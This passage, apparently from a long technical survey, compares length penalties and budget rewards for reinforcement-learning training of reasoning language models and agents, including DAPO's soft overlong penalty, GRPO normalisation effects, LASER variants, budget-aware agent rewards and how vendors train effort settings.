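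GRPO's normalisation cancels any common rescaling of the penalty and the correctness reward, so the maximum penalty matters only as a fraction of the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. With rewards of 1 and −1, a maximum penalty of 1 is half the gap. Swift's *Reward Function*, which documents the ms-swift training library, and Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, which documents the TRL library, both pair the same penalty with an accuracy reward of 1 or 0. The maximum penalty then equals the whole gap, and a correct response that finishes right at the limit scores 0, the same as a short wrong one.

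Developers must also decide whether to penalise wrong answers for length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, with a limit of 14,000 tokens and a 2,000-token zone, but applies it only to correct responses. The table shows how these choices affect the group of four, with GRPO's normalisation and the same halfway position in the zone throughout.

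| Response | No penalty | Penalty on all, rewards 1 and −1 | Penalty on all, rewards 1 and 0 | Penalty on correct only, rewards 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | +1.00 | +1.15 | +1.18 | +1.26 |
| Correct, halfway through the zone | +1.00 | +0.73 | +0.51 | +0.70 |
| Wrong, short | −1.00 | −0.52 | −0.17 | −0.98 |
| Truncated | −1.00 | −1.36 | −1.52 | −0.98 |

With rewards of 1 and 0, the model learns very little from the short wrong answer. Either halving the penalty to 0.5 or rescaling the correctness reward to 1 and −1 exactly restores the advantages in the second column.

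With rewards of 1 and 0, a truncated response scores −1, as in Tan and colleagues' scheme, so short wrong answers can again gain a positive advantage. With rewards of 1 and −1, this happens only when there are more than two truncated responses for every correct one, assuming the other responses end before the penalty zone. For example, with one correct, four wrong and three truncated responses, each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.13.

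Restricting the penalty to correct responses rules this out, because every wrong or truncated response then gets the same reward, the lowest in the group. It also avoids rewarding a short wrong guess more than a long failed attempt, a difference that can contribute to collapse. *Shorten After You’re Right* also penalises length only in correct responses.

However, penalising only correct responses narrows the reward gap between right and wrong answers of the same length. The gap falls from two points to one by the end of the zone, whereas it stays at two if every response is penalised. The model therefore learns less from problems it can solve only with very long reasoning. Truncated responses also score no worse than finished wrong ones, so the reward does less to encourage finishing when the answer will be wrong. Penalising every response seems the better choice for a run where truncated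 responses are mostly repetition, but penalising only correct ones is safer where many groups have few correct answers.

Li and colleagues object to any length term in the reward, including *DAPO*'s, because it creates an incentive separate from correctness. With this penalty, the incentive exists only inside the zone, which limits the damage. The objection is strongest for groups in which every answer is wrong. If three wrong responses score −1 and a truncated one scores −2, the first three each get an advantage of +0.58 and the truncated one gets −1.73. Lowering the maximum penalty to 0.1 would give the same four advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling discards such groups based on correctness, so the model learns nothing about length from them. Using the penalty without dynamic sampling keeps these groups in training, which makes it a different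 method from *DAPO*'s.

### Interrupting the reasoning instead

Another way to deal with long responses is to make the model answer before it runs out of tokens. Khatri and colleagues did this in ScaleRL, the recipe they recommend for long training runs. Their main setup allows 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 more for the written solution. If the model is still reasoning at a randomly chosen point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the program inserts "Okay, time is up. Let me stop thinking and formulate a final answer now." and the marker that closes the reasoning. The model then writes its solution from what it has worked out so far. The random timing is meant to teach the model to cope with different reasoning lengths.

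A soft penalty still leaves some responses cut off before they give an answer. With interruption, the checker usually has an answer to score, so a response that had effectively solved the problem can still earn full reward. One that needed another thousand tokens will often give a wrong answer and fail, but the failure at least reflects how far the model had got. Some responses still hit the limit while writing the solution. Khatri and colleagues report that, for over 90% of training on the 8-billion-parameter model, fewer than 5% of responses were truncated. Truncation was even rarer on a much larger model, and they attribute this partly to the model being better at following the instruction to stop.

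To compare the two methods, they replaced interruption with the correct-only penalty in the 8-billion-parameter recipe and changed nothing else. Each run used 16,000 GPU-hours, or about 200 hours on 80 GPUs. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 held-out math problems, with 16 responses to each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores to estimate the accuracy at which training would level off and how quickly it would get there.

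The penalty did not improve on interruption. The estimated final accuracies of all the variants in this set of experiments were within 0.02 of one another, which is the team's margin of error. The team derived that margin from three repeated runs of the full recipe, in which the estimate varied by at most 0.015.

This is better evidence than the three-point gain on AIME, since it comes with an estimate of run-to-run variation and a test set more than 30 times as large. But both runs controlled response length, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened with neither method. It also covers only one set of penalty settings, and a wider zone or a penalty on all responses might have done better or worse. The training recipe already had several other features to keep training stable.

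Because the soft penalty and interruption do not differ in accuracy, developers can choose between them on practical grounds. The penalty needs only a change to the reward function, while interruption needs a response format that separates reasoning from answer and generation software that can insert text partway through. Developers should also leave the inserted words out of the loss, because the model did not generate them. A model trained with interruption may come to depend on it, so testers should check how the model performs without interruption. Interruption is still preferable when many responses contain good reasoning but reach the length limit before finishing, because the soft penalty would only lower their scores further.

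### Settings and common mistakes

The main libraries use the same quantities under different names. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* shows a full configuration for NeMo RL, and AgentScope's *trinity.common.rewards.dapo_reward module* lists the equivalent settings for Trinity-RFT.

| Library | Length limit M | Zone width W | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo RL | `max_response_length` | `overlong_buffer_length` | `overlong_buffer_penalty` |
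| verl | `max_response_length` | `overlong_buffer.len` | `penalty_factor` |
| Trinity-RFT | `max_response_length` | `cache_length` | `penalty_factor` |
| ms-swift | `soft_max_length` | `soft_cache_length` | Fixed at 1 |
| TRL | `max_completion_len` | `soft_punish_cache` | Fixed at 1 |

The original settings are M = 20,480, W = 4,096 and a maximum penalty of 1. NeMo RL, verl and Trinity-RFT also have a switch that turns the penalty on.

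The easiest mistake is to enter 16,384, where the penalty zone starts, as the length limit. This is easy to do because the original paper calls 16,384 the "expected maximum length", while the maximum in its formula is 20,480. The text of verl's guide describes the penalty as growing once a response exceeds `max_response_length`, but the code below it starts the penalty 4,096 tokens earlier. The documentation for NVIDIA's `nemo_rl.algorithms.reward_functions` has the same error, although the company's longer guide describes the rule correctly.

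With M at 16,384 and W at 4,096, the penalty begins at 12,288 tokens. If generation continues to 20,480, the formula deducts a full point from every correct response longer than 16,384 tokens. verl's code has no floor at −1, so if its generation limit were set separately in this way, the penalty would grow to −2 at 20,480 tokens. The opposite mismatch, which is harder to notice, occurs when generation stops at 16,384 but the penalty function's limit is still 20,480. No response then enters the penalty zone, so the penalty has no effect.

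Misleading labels can also easily lead developers to enter the start of the zone as its width. NVIDIA's sample configuration describes the width as "Threshold before penalties apply", and Hugging Face calls it the minimum length of the completion. A developer who follows either description and enters 16,384 gets a zone that starts at 4,096 tokens. A correct response of 12,288 tokens then loses half a point, and a penalty meant for the last fifth of the range pushes the model to be brief in general.

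The NVIDIA example also labels the maximum penalty "Penalty per excess token". Taken literally, its value of 1.0 would deduct 2,048 points from a response halfway through the zone. Changing the value to 1/4,096 to match the label would in effect switch the penalty off for most groups.

Two other settings in NeMo RL can make the soft penalty too heavy or disable it. The sample configuration rescales correctness rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1, but the default rescaling leaves them at 0 and 1. Turning rescaling on without setting the lower target to −1 therefore makes the penalty twice as heavy as intended. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL* explains that the program also skips the soft penalty whenever `stop_properly_penalty_coef`, a separate setting for truncated responses, has a value. Even 1.0, which means no reduction for truncated responses, disables the soft penalty,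 so the setting has to be null.

Published "DAPO" configurations don't always match the recipe behind the paper's best result. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* and Swift's page about *DAPO* both give settings that turn on overlong filtering together with the soft penalty. Filtering then stops the largest penalties from acting on the truncated responses that received them. In the group of four, the truncated response's advantage would go from −1.36 to 0. The penalty would still discourage long responses that finish inside the zone, but a developer who wants to discourage truncation should turn filtering off.

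In verl, dynamic sampling can filter groups by either accuracy or total reward. Accuracy is the right choice with a length penalty because it removes groups whose responses differ only in length. NVIDIA's version keeps any group whose rewards vary, so a developer should check whether it compares rewards from before or after the penalty. Hugging Face's configuration has no dynamic sampling, so TRL users can still have the problem Li and colleagues raise about all-wrong groups.

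A short test before training catches most of these errors. The developer can run the reward function on made-up correct responses of 16,384, 18,432 and 20,480 tokens and check that the total rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and that a truncated response gets −2. During training, it helps to log both how many responses finish inside the zone and how many hit the limit. According to verl (2025), a `clip_ratio` above 0.1 often means too much truncation. This metric is easy to confuse with the settings `clip_ratio_low` and `clip_ratio_high`, which limit how far an update can move token probabilities.

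## Rewarding shorter correct answers at every length

*DAPO*'s soft penalty acts only just below the length limit, so a developer who wants cheaper responses needs a rule that covers shorter ones too. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, put most of these rules into one form:

reward = correctness + λ × S

S is a score for length, and λ determines which responses it applies to. The developer has to choose what S measures length against (the rest of the group, a target, or a budget stated in the prompt) and whether to penalize wrong answers for length too.

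### Length measured against the group

Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 (2025) scores each response by where its length L falls between the shortest and the longest response in its group:

S = 0.5 − (L − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response gets S added to its reward, so it gains half a point if it is the shortest in the group and loses half a point if it is the longest. A wrong response gets S only when S is negative, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

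Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, leave wrong answers at 0 and give each correct one

1 − α × σ((L − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct responses to the same problem. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Comparing lengths within each problem avoids larger penalties on hard problems just because their solutions are longer. The sigmoid limits the penalty on an abnormally long response, so every correct response scores above every wrong one.

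After 100 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, at similar accuracy. On AIME 2024, it used 16% fewer tokens and scored slightly higher.

Both rules share the weakness that they measure length relative to other responses, so they keep favoring shorter responses for as long as lengths vary at all. If a problem has two correct responses, Arora and Zanette's formula puts them one standard deviation either side of the mean, so their rewards differ by 0.46α whether they have 1,000 and 1,100 tokens or 1,000 and 9,000. Under the Kimi k1.5 rule, the shortest and longest responses in a group differ by a full point of S, even if they have 1,000 and 1,100 tokens.

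Liu, Zhou and colleagues saw what looks like the result of this when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with Arora and Zanette's reward. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 83.9% to between 74% and 78%, although AIME scores held up at most settings. Oddly, the weakest penalty (α = 0.05) lowered MATH-500 accuracy as much as the strongest (α = 0.4).

The training algorithm may explain this. When every response in a group is correct, as often happens on easy problems, the rewards differ only because of length, so GRPO's division by their standard deviation cancels α. Arora and Zanette had instead computed the advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other responses, with no division, so α kept its effect.

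### A bonus for finishing under a target

With a fixed target length, the reward stops favoring shorter correct responses once they meet the target. LASER, the rule that Liu, Zhou and colleagues propose, gives a correct response 1 point, plus 0.5 if it is no longer than the target. A wrong response gets −0.5 at any length. With a target of 4,096 tokens and a length limit of 16,384, truncation is rare, and a correct response of 5,000 tokens still scores far above a wrong one.

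The idea behind LASER came from an experiment with plain truncation. Training the same small model under an 8,192-token limit shortened its average response by 71% and lowered its average accuracy by only 1.6 points. But accuracy fell by 4.1 points on AIME, where more than three quarters of the original model's responses were over the limit. LASER keeps the threshold but does not count a long correct answer as a failure.

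A step reward also has drawbacks. With a target of 4,096 tokens, a correct response of 4,096 tokens scores 1.5 and one of 4,097 scores 1, while correct responses of 500 and 4,000 tokens both score 1.5. If all the correct responses in a group are over the target, none gets the bonus and the model learns nothing about length from that group. A target far below the model's current lengths can therefore have little effect.

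LASER-D sets a separate target for easy, medium and hard problems and updates the targets during training. It sorts problems by how many responses in the group are correct, with cut-offs at one third and two thirds. Every 20 steps or so, the program samples responses to about 500 monitoring problems and looks for the shortest target that satisfies

(share of responses that fit under the target) × (minimum number correct at that difficulty) ≥ 1

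With eight responses per problem, the minimum is six for easy problems, three for medium and one for hard. The target must therefore be long enough for a sixth of the responses to easy problems, a third of those to medium problems, and all of those to hard ones. In practice, there is almost no pressure to shorten responses to hard problems. Monitoring added 3.5% to the computation.

Other methods base the target length on the model's shortest correct answer. HAPO keeps a record of the shortest one so far, according to *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning methods. ShorterBetter uses the shortest one in the current group of responses, according to *APR* (2026). With either method, one lucky guess can set the target for a problem that normally needs longer reasoning. LASER-D reduces this risk by pooling many problems.

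In the 1.5-billion-parameter comparison, LASER with a 4,096-token target reached an average accuracy of 58.7% over four sets of mathematics problems, using 3,636 tokens per response. LASER-D reached 60.3% with 3,520 tokens, and the best reported run with Arora and Zanette's group-relative reward reached 55.1% with 3,402. Each figure comes from a single training run, so LASER-D's lead over LASER is much less certain than the lead both have over Arora and Zanette's reward. *DLER* disputes how much the reward formula matters once the optimisation is sound.

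### Charging more on easy problems

The adaptive length penalty (ALP), from *Just Enough Thinking* (2025), has no target. It charges for every token, at a price that depends on how often the model solves the problem:

reward = correctness − β × L × max(p, 1/K)

Here p is the share of the K responses in the group that are correct, and β sets the overall size of the penalty. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about video, uses a version that divides L by a reference length of 512 and sets β at 0.2. Before a further adjustment for the type of response, a response twice the reference length loses 0.4 points if the whole group is correct and 0.05 points if only one in eight responses is.

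The minimum of 1/K leaves a small length penalty on problems that the model never solves, and GRPO scales it up to full size, as it does with the soft penalty. A developer using ALP should therefore discard groups in which every response is wrong, or switch to Dr. GRPO.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies the same idea to the soft penalty near the length limit. It multiplies the penalty on a correct response by pᵞ, where γ ≥ 0. With γ = 1, a correct response to a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time receives a quarter of the usual penalty. Wrong responses get a fixed fraction of the penalty, and truncated ones always get all of it, so that the model cannot benefit from running to the limit.

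Rules that penalize length only in correct answers already adjust for difficulty to some extent. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its right and wrong responses are about equally long, a penalty of β per token on correct responses averages β × p per token across all responses. ALP applies the same average penalty but spreads it over right and wrong responses alike. The larger average penalty on easier problems may be one reason why Arora and Zanette's method shortened responses most on the easiest test, although their formula has no term for difficulty.

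A-DLP, by Su and Cardie, adjusts the price to the model's overall accuracy instead. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), another survey, describes a coefficient that changes in real time with accuracy, and *APR* adds that the yardstick is the accuracy of a reference model. In its simplest form, the rule is

reward = correctness − λ × L

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (current accuracy − reference accuracy))

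where η sets how fast λ moves. While the model beats the reference, tokens become more expensive. When it falls behind, they become cheaper, until λ reaches zero and the penalty disappears. This saves the developer from guessing a coefficient in advance. But λ responds only after accuracy has already moved, and since it follows an average, gains on easy problems can hide a loss on hard ones.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) proves that any fixed per-token penalty lowers accuracy. Suppose accuracy rises with response length L and levels off at L*. A model that maximises accuracy minus λL stops where the next token adds exactly λ to its accuracy. Beyond L* another token adds nothing, so the model stops before L*, while more tokens would still raise its accuracy.

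The loss in this proof can be small. At the length that maximizes the penalized reward, the accuracy lost is at most λ times the number of tokens saved, because otherwise continuing to L* would have scored higher. If λ is 0.001 per thousand tokens, saving 5,000 tokens lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The proof also assumes that responses start at length L*, but GRPO's averaging rule can make them longer than is useful. The proof doesn't apply to a bonus with a target length above L*, because that bonus gives no reward for shortening a response already under the target.

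### One group under three rules

LASER-DE is a variant of LASER-D that also gives 0.5 points to wrong responses longer than the target. The table compares it with the two group-relative rules on a group with correct responses of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and wrong ones of 3,000 and 10,000. Each cell gives the reward, then the GRPO advantage. Wrong responses have a base reward of −0.5 under LASER-DE and 0 under the other two rules.

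| Response | Kimi k1.5 | Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | LASER-DE, target 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1.50 (+1.26) | 0.95 (+1.10) | 1.50 (+1.26) |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 1.00 (+0.63) | 0.85 (+0.89) | 1.00 (+0.63) |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | 0 (−0.63) | 0 (−1.00) | −0.50 (−1.26) |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −0.50 (−1.26) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.63) |

All three rules rank the short correct answer first and the long correct one second. They differ on the wrong answers. Kimi k1.5 pushes the long wrong answer down twice as hard as the short one, LASER-DE does the reverse, and Arora and Zanette's rule treats them equally.

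### Long wrong answers

Kimi k1.5's penalty on long incorrect answers is easy to defend as a way to save compute. These answers use the most compute without solving the problem, and truncation experiments have shown that much of their text may be repetition.

The argument for LASER-DE is that a long wrong response may be a search that has not yet succeeded, and that a model that learns to give up early on hard problems will never find the solutions. Suppose the model has the same probability p of being right whether it stops before or after the target length. Its expected reward under LASER-DE is 1.5p − 0.5(1 − p), or 2p − 0.5, if it stops before the target, and p if it stops after. Stopping early gives a higher expected reward only if p is above one half, so the model does best to finish quickly when it is probably right and to continue when it is probably wrong. With Kimi k1.5's rule and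 the same assumption, a shorter response never has a lower expected reward.

Yeo and colleagues (2025) had the same aim with their cosine reward, which changes smoothly with length up to the limit M:

reward = end + ½ × (start − end) × (1 + cos(πL/M))

"Start" is the reward for a response of almost no length, and "end" is the reward just before the limit. The start is higher than the end for correct answers, so their reward falls with length, while wrong answers have a lower start, so their reward rises. If the limit is 16,000 tokens and wrong answers start at −1 and end at 0, the 3,000-token failure in the table would get −0.92 and the 10,000-token one −0.31. Responses that hit the limit get a separate penalty, since otherwise wrong answers would earn the most reward by continuing until they were cut off.

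Neither rule checks whether the extra tokens contain any searching, so a model can get the higher reward for a wrong answer by padding it. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues' experiments, models trained with LASER-DE wrote about as much as those trained with LASER-D, so there was no visible sign of padding. But the exploration didn't clearly improve accuracy either. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, LASER-DE had the higher average accuracy at two of three target settings and LASER-D at the third. On the 7-billion-parameter model, LASER-D had the higher average accuracy, 75.4% to 74.0%, and also led by 58.3% to 55.8% on AIME, where exploration ought to matter most.

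A middle option is to leave wrong answers out of the length score, as LASER and LASER-D also do. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that training was more stable this way with an earlier method, Short-RL, though the reason was still an open question. Practice varies even within one project. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, reports penalizing tool calls in every attempt when training for office-type knowledge work, but only in correct attempts when training for search and tool use.

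Well below the length limit, the better default is to leave out the length term for wrong answers. There is little evidence that favoring either shorter or longer wrong answers helps, and length in that range is a poor sign that a response has gone wrong.

### Charging only the steps that add little

All the rules so far score the whole response. If a response solves the problem in 1,500 tokens and spends another 2,000 rechecking the answer, the penalty applies to the decisive step as much as to the rechecking. *APR* makes this objection to LASER, ALP and A-DLP, arguing that they risk removing steps the model needs.

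*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes SWAP, which divides the reasoning into steps and estimates how much progress each one makes towards the correct answer. It then moves the penalty onto the steps that contribute least. In outline,

penalty on step k = total length penalty × wₖ

where the weights wₖ add up to 1 and are largest for the least useful steps. If a response earns a total penalty of 0.4 and one redundant check has a weight of 0.5, that check carries 0.2, and a step that does most of the work carries almost nothing.

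Comparisons on a 1.5-billion-parameter model support targeting the penalty rather than applying it uniformly. SWAP reduced average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens at the same accuracy, while a uniform penalty greatly reduced accuracy on AIME. Rewarding progress alone, without a reward for the final answer, was the only variant that was less accurate than the starting model, by 2.3%. A penalty on the final reward alone cut length by over 56%, so the stepwise part mainly protects accuracy.

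SWAP's effect depends heavily on how it estimates progress. A check that confirms a correct result adds little measured progress because the model was already likely to reach the right answer, but the same habit catches errors on other problems. A step that rules out a false approach can also seem to add little. SWAP could therefore train the model to check its work less carefully without changing its accuracy on familiar problems.

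### Budgets stated in the prompt

A developer can also let the user choose the length. L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), adds an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each problem, with a number n that varies during training. It has two versions:

L1-Exact: reward = correctness − α × |L − n|

L1-Max: reward = correctness × clip(α × (n − L) + δ, 0, 1)

Here "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. L1-Exact penalises responses both shorter and longer than n tokens. L1-Max treats n as a maximum. A correct response of exactly n tokens gets δ, and the reward rises as the response gets shorter and falls gradually as it gets longer. The L1-Max formula in Liu, Zhou and colleagues' table mistakenly has L − n instead of n − L, which would reward longer responses.

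The exact version rewards a model for approaching a given length, so the model can fill the space with repetition. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem for a model that generates search queries. It concludes that a length rule should only discourage excess, and that further shortening has no value unless the output remains good. By that standard, L1-Max also goes slightly too far, because it rewards shorter outputs within the budget until the reward reaches 1.

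Training with stated budgets is also harder when the budgets span a wide range. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues used L1-Max, rewards rose steadily with a context of 4,096 tokens, but with 16,384 tokens rewards fluctuated and the model did worse than with other methods. They suggest that spreading budgets over so many values leaves the model too few examples near any one of them.

### Eleven rewards for agents with a budget

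An agent works over many turns, calling tools or running code and reading the results, so it has to divide its budget across those turns. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven training objectives for this setting. One was plain task success, and the other ten took account of the budget.

They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out requests in simulated apps, and on a simple grid-based game. The budget was set in tokens, tool calls or turns, and they trained a separate model for each type. At every turn, the prompt gave the total budget and the amount left. Episodes could normally run past the budget so that training could penalise going over it.

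In the table, R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and c is the agent's spending divided by its budget. The last column shows how far, on average, each rule fell short of the best rule at the same budget, in percentage points of tasks solved within budget.

| Rule | Reward | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | R − ½(c − 1), up to ½ off, minus a learned charge of up to ½ for any overspend | 2.92 |
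| Gate | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | R − c/2, up to 1 off | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R within budget; R + 1 − 2σ(2(c − 1)) beyond it | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | R within budget; R × e^(−2(c − 1)) beyond it | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | R minus a learned charge of up to 1 for any overspend | 7.46 |
| Trunc | Stop the agent at the budget, then R | 7.56 |
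| Linear-Mag | R − ½(c − 1), up to ½ off | 14.01 |

The learned penalties in Dual and Rate rise for any budget the agent exceeds too often and fall for budgets it stays within. They work like A-DLP's coefficient, but respond to budget overruns instead of accuracy.

Telling a model what its budget was did not reliably make it stay within that budget. With 36 turns allowed, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget, and the smaller one solved 19%. Training on task success alone raised these rates, but compliance with the budget remained weak. The better budget rewards raised both success within budget and compliance, including at budgets that had not appeared in training. With only ten turns, models trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 tool calls per turn, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32 turns. The model trained on success alone made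 about one call per turn regardless of budget, although its prompt contained the same advice to combine calls.

Linear-Mag, which adapts *DAPO*'s soft penalty, did worst, but this is weaker evidence against such a penalty than it looks. *DAPO*'s penalty ends at the limit, while Linear-Mag's begins at the budget and reaches its maximum at twice the budget. A success that exceeds the budget by 20% still earns 0.9, but the test counts it as a failure. Sigmoid-Gate has a similar shape just past the budget but is twice as steep, and its shortfall is about a quarter as large. Lamb and colleagues took the coefficient of ½ from *DAPO*'s reward scale and did not tune it, so the penalty may have been too weak.

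Gate and Trunc credit the same successes, but Gate lets the agent finish before scoring it. Gate's smaller shortfall suggests that a model learns something from having its over-budget runs marked down, which cannot happen if the program stops it at the budget. Wu and colleagues found instead that stopping at the target worked best for single mathematics responses. Agents working under many different budgets may need the extra signal more than a model with one fixed target does. Stopping early also saves the compute needed to generate the extra turns.

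Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most reliably, but it also reduced the number of successes. Under this rule, a failure within the budget scores 0 and a success just over it scores −1, so an agent close to its limit does best to stop, even if it hasn't finished the task.

Most comparisons used one training run per rule, and Lamb and colleagues say they ran too few repeats to rank the leading rules. Dual, Gate, Linear-Cost and Sigmoid-Gate differ by less than one point, which makes Gate attractive as the simplest of the four. No rule achieved perfect compliance, so a strict budget still needs an external cut-off.

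*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) goes further than most of these rules in rewarding low use of the budget. It trains a search agent with a bonus for correct answers that depends on the unused share of the budget, (total − used)/total, multiplied by a factor that compares the attempt with the correct attempt in the group that used the least. An agent that answers correctly with two of its ten searches gets 0.8 for the first factor. This bonus suits a user who pays for each search, but it works against the instruction of a user who has set a large budget because the question is difficult. Gate fits the second user better because its reward doesn't depend on how much the agent uses within the budget.

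### How developers train effort settings

Many current models offer a choice of reasoning effort, such as low, medium and high. The setting is usually given as text in the model's prompt, and it works only because training has linked that text to a certain length of reasoning. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* reviews what developers had disclosed by mid-2026. OpenAI had not explained how it trained the settings in GPT-5.6 or its open-weight gpt-oss models, so the public details come from other companies' open-weight models.

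Thinking Machines' Inkling is the closest to L1. During reinforcement learning, the system message gives an effort value and the reward charges for each token, with a higher charge at lower effort. Raschka suggests that the reward is roughly

correctness − λ(effort) × L

but the company has not published the formula or the charges. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, a page of its developer documentation, gives the range as 0 up to but not including 1, with 0.9 as the default. It advises developers to try several values on their own task before generating training data, since the number does not correspond to a fixed quantity of tokens.

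Other companies train a separate model for each level and then combine them. DeepSeek's V4 model card lists three modes, called Non-think, Think High and Think Max. According to Raschka, each mode was trained with its own context window and length penalty, and Think Max had a larger window and a milder penalty. DeepSeek then used on-policy distillation, in which a single model generates responses and learns to match what the specialised models would have written at each point. The V4 report does not specify the penalty. Lamb and colleagues attribute their Linear-Cost rule to the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which would mean that its length penalty applied from the first token.

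For Kimi K3, Moonshot estimated a token budget for each training problem. On simple checkable tasks, it gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for any response over the budget. It trained the max-effort version first, with a generous budget, then lowered the budget to produce the high- and low-effort versions. It trained all three versions for each of general tasks, general agents and coding agents, and distilled the resulting nine models into one. According to Kimi (2026), the model launched with only max effort, with the other two levels to follow.

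K3's reward is the Gate-Neg rule from the agent comparison. Unlike Arora and Zanette's reward, it doesn't guarantee that a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. That makes sense for a low-effort mode, where the user has asked for a quick answer. It would be risky with one budget for all problems, because the model would learn to guess on the hard ones, but K3's separate estimate for each problem reduces that risk.

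NVIDIA relied more on imitation for Nemotron 3 Ultra. It first trained the model's medium-effort mode on examples written by a gpt-oss model at medium effort, then used that mode for about 2.5% of the prompts in reinforcement learning, with a reward adjusted for length. NVIDIA also trained the model on reasoning cut off at random points and followed by the original final answer, so that it could still answer if a user's program ended the reasoning early. Qwen3 can also continue from interrupted reasoning, although its developers did not train it to do so.

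A fixed budget can also leave a model unable to use more tokens when a user allows them. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that had trained under rigid budgets and kept their reasoning short even on problems where more would have helped. Moonshot's remedy, called Toggle, switches every m training steps between a phase with ordinary rewards and a phase with a budget. In the budget phase,

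reward = correctness if L ≤ budget or group accuracy < λ, otherwise 0

The budget for each problem is a chosen percentile of the lengths of its correct responses, measured once at the start of training. The threshold λ keeps the budget from applying to problems the model cannot yet solve reliably. On Kimi K2 Thinking, Toggle reduced output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss in test scores. Training used only mathematics and programming, but responses to science and general-knowledge questions also became shorter. Toggle produces a single model with shorter responses and no setting for the user to choose.

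## Preventing collapse when length enters the reward

Under GRPO, a length penalty of at most 0.1 can matter as much as a correctness reward of 1, because the algorithm rescales reward differences within each group of responses. Several teams have seen training collapse after they added a length reward. Responses shorten for a while with little loss of accuracy, then accuracy and length fall together and stay low.

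### How a small length difference becomes a full-size advantage

Suppose a group has four correct responses, of which three earn 1 and the longest earns 0.5. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.217, so the three shorter responses each get an advantage of +0.58 and the longest gets −1.73. The advantages would be the same if the longest response had earned 0.99.

When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a single wrong response greatly reduces the penalty for length, mainly because it raises that standard deviation. In a group of 16, suppose fourteen correct responses earn 1, a longer correct one earns 0.9 and a wrong one earns 0. The longer response gets an advantage of −0.13. If the wrong response had been another short correct one, the longer response would get −3.87, about 30 times as large a penalty for the same deduction of 0.1.

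In a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in magnitude, which is 3.87 for a group of 16. A response reaches that limit when all the others have the same reward and it has a different one. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same effect for plain right-or-wrong rewards, where failures on a nearly mastered problem get larger negative advantages as they become rarer. With a length reward, a long correct response can get a large negative advantage in the same way.

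Groups of wrong responses have the same problem. If two wrong responses of 3,000 and 3,001 tokens differ only in their length penalty, their advantages are +1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference. Programs that use the sample standard deviation give ±0.71. A small constant in the denominator, 10⁻⁶ in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), offers little protection. With a penalty of 0.01 spread over 8,192 tokens, a gap of 100 tokens changes the reward by about 0.00012, far more than the constant.

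Dynamic sampling based on correctness is the simplest safeguard because it discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. However, the length reward then acts only on mixed groups, even though all-correct groups come from the problems the model finds easiest, where shorter responses are least likely to do harm.

### When a correct response gets a negative advantage

When a group contains both correct and wrong responses, a length penalty can push a correct response below the group's average, so the update makes a valid solution less likely. In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main reason length penalties reduce accuracy. Their example has three correct responses of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and three wrong ones. Arora and Zanette's reward gives the correct responses scores of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantage of the longest one falls from +1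 to −0.17.

Those scores are for a penalty strength α of 1, the extreme end of its range. Li, Chen and colleagues tested values from 0.05 to 0.2. At 0.2, the longest correct response in the example would keep an advantage of +0.86.

The danger is greater when most of the group is right. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, derive the advantage for a penalty of γ per token on correct responses. Rearranged, and before division by the standard deviation, it is

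advantage of a correct response = (1 − ρ)(1 − γL̄) − γ(L − L̄)

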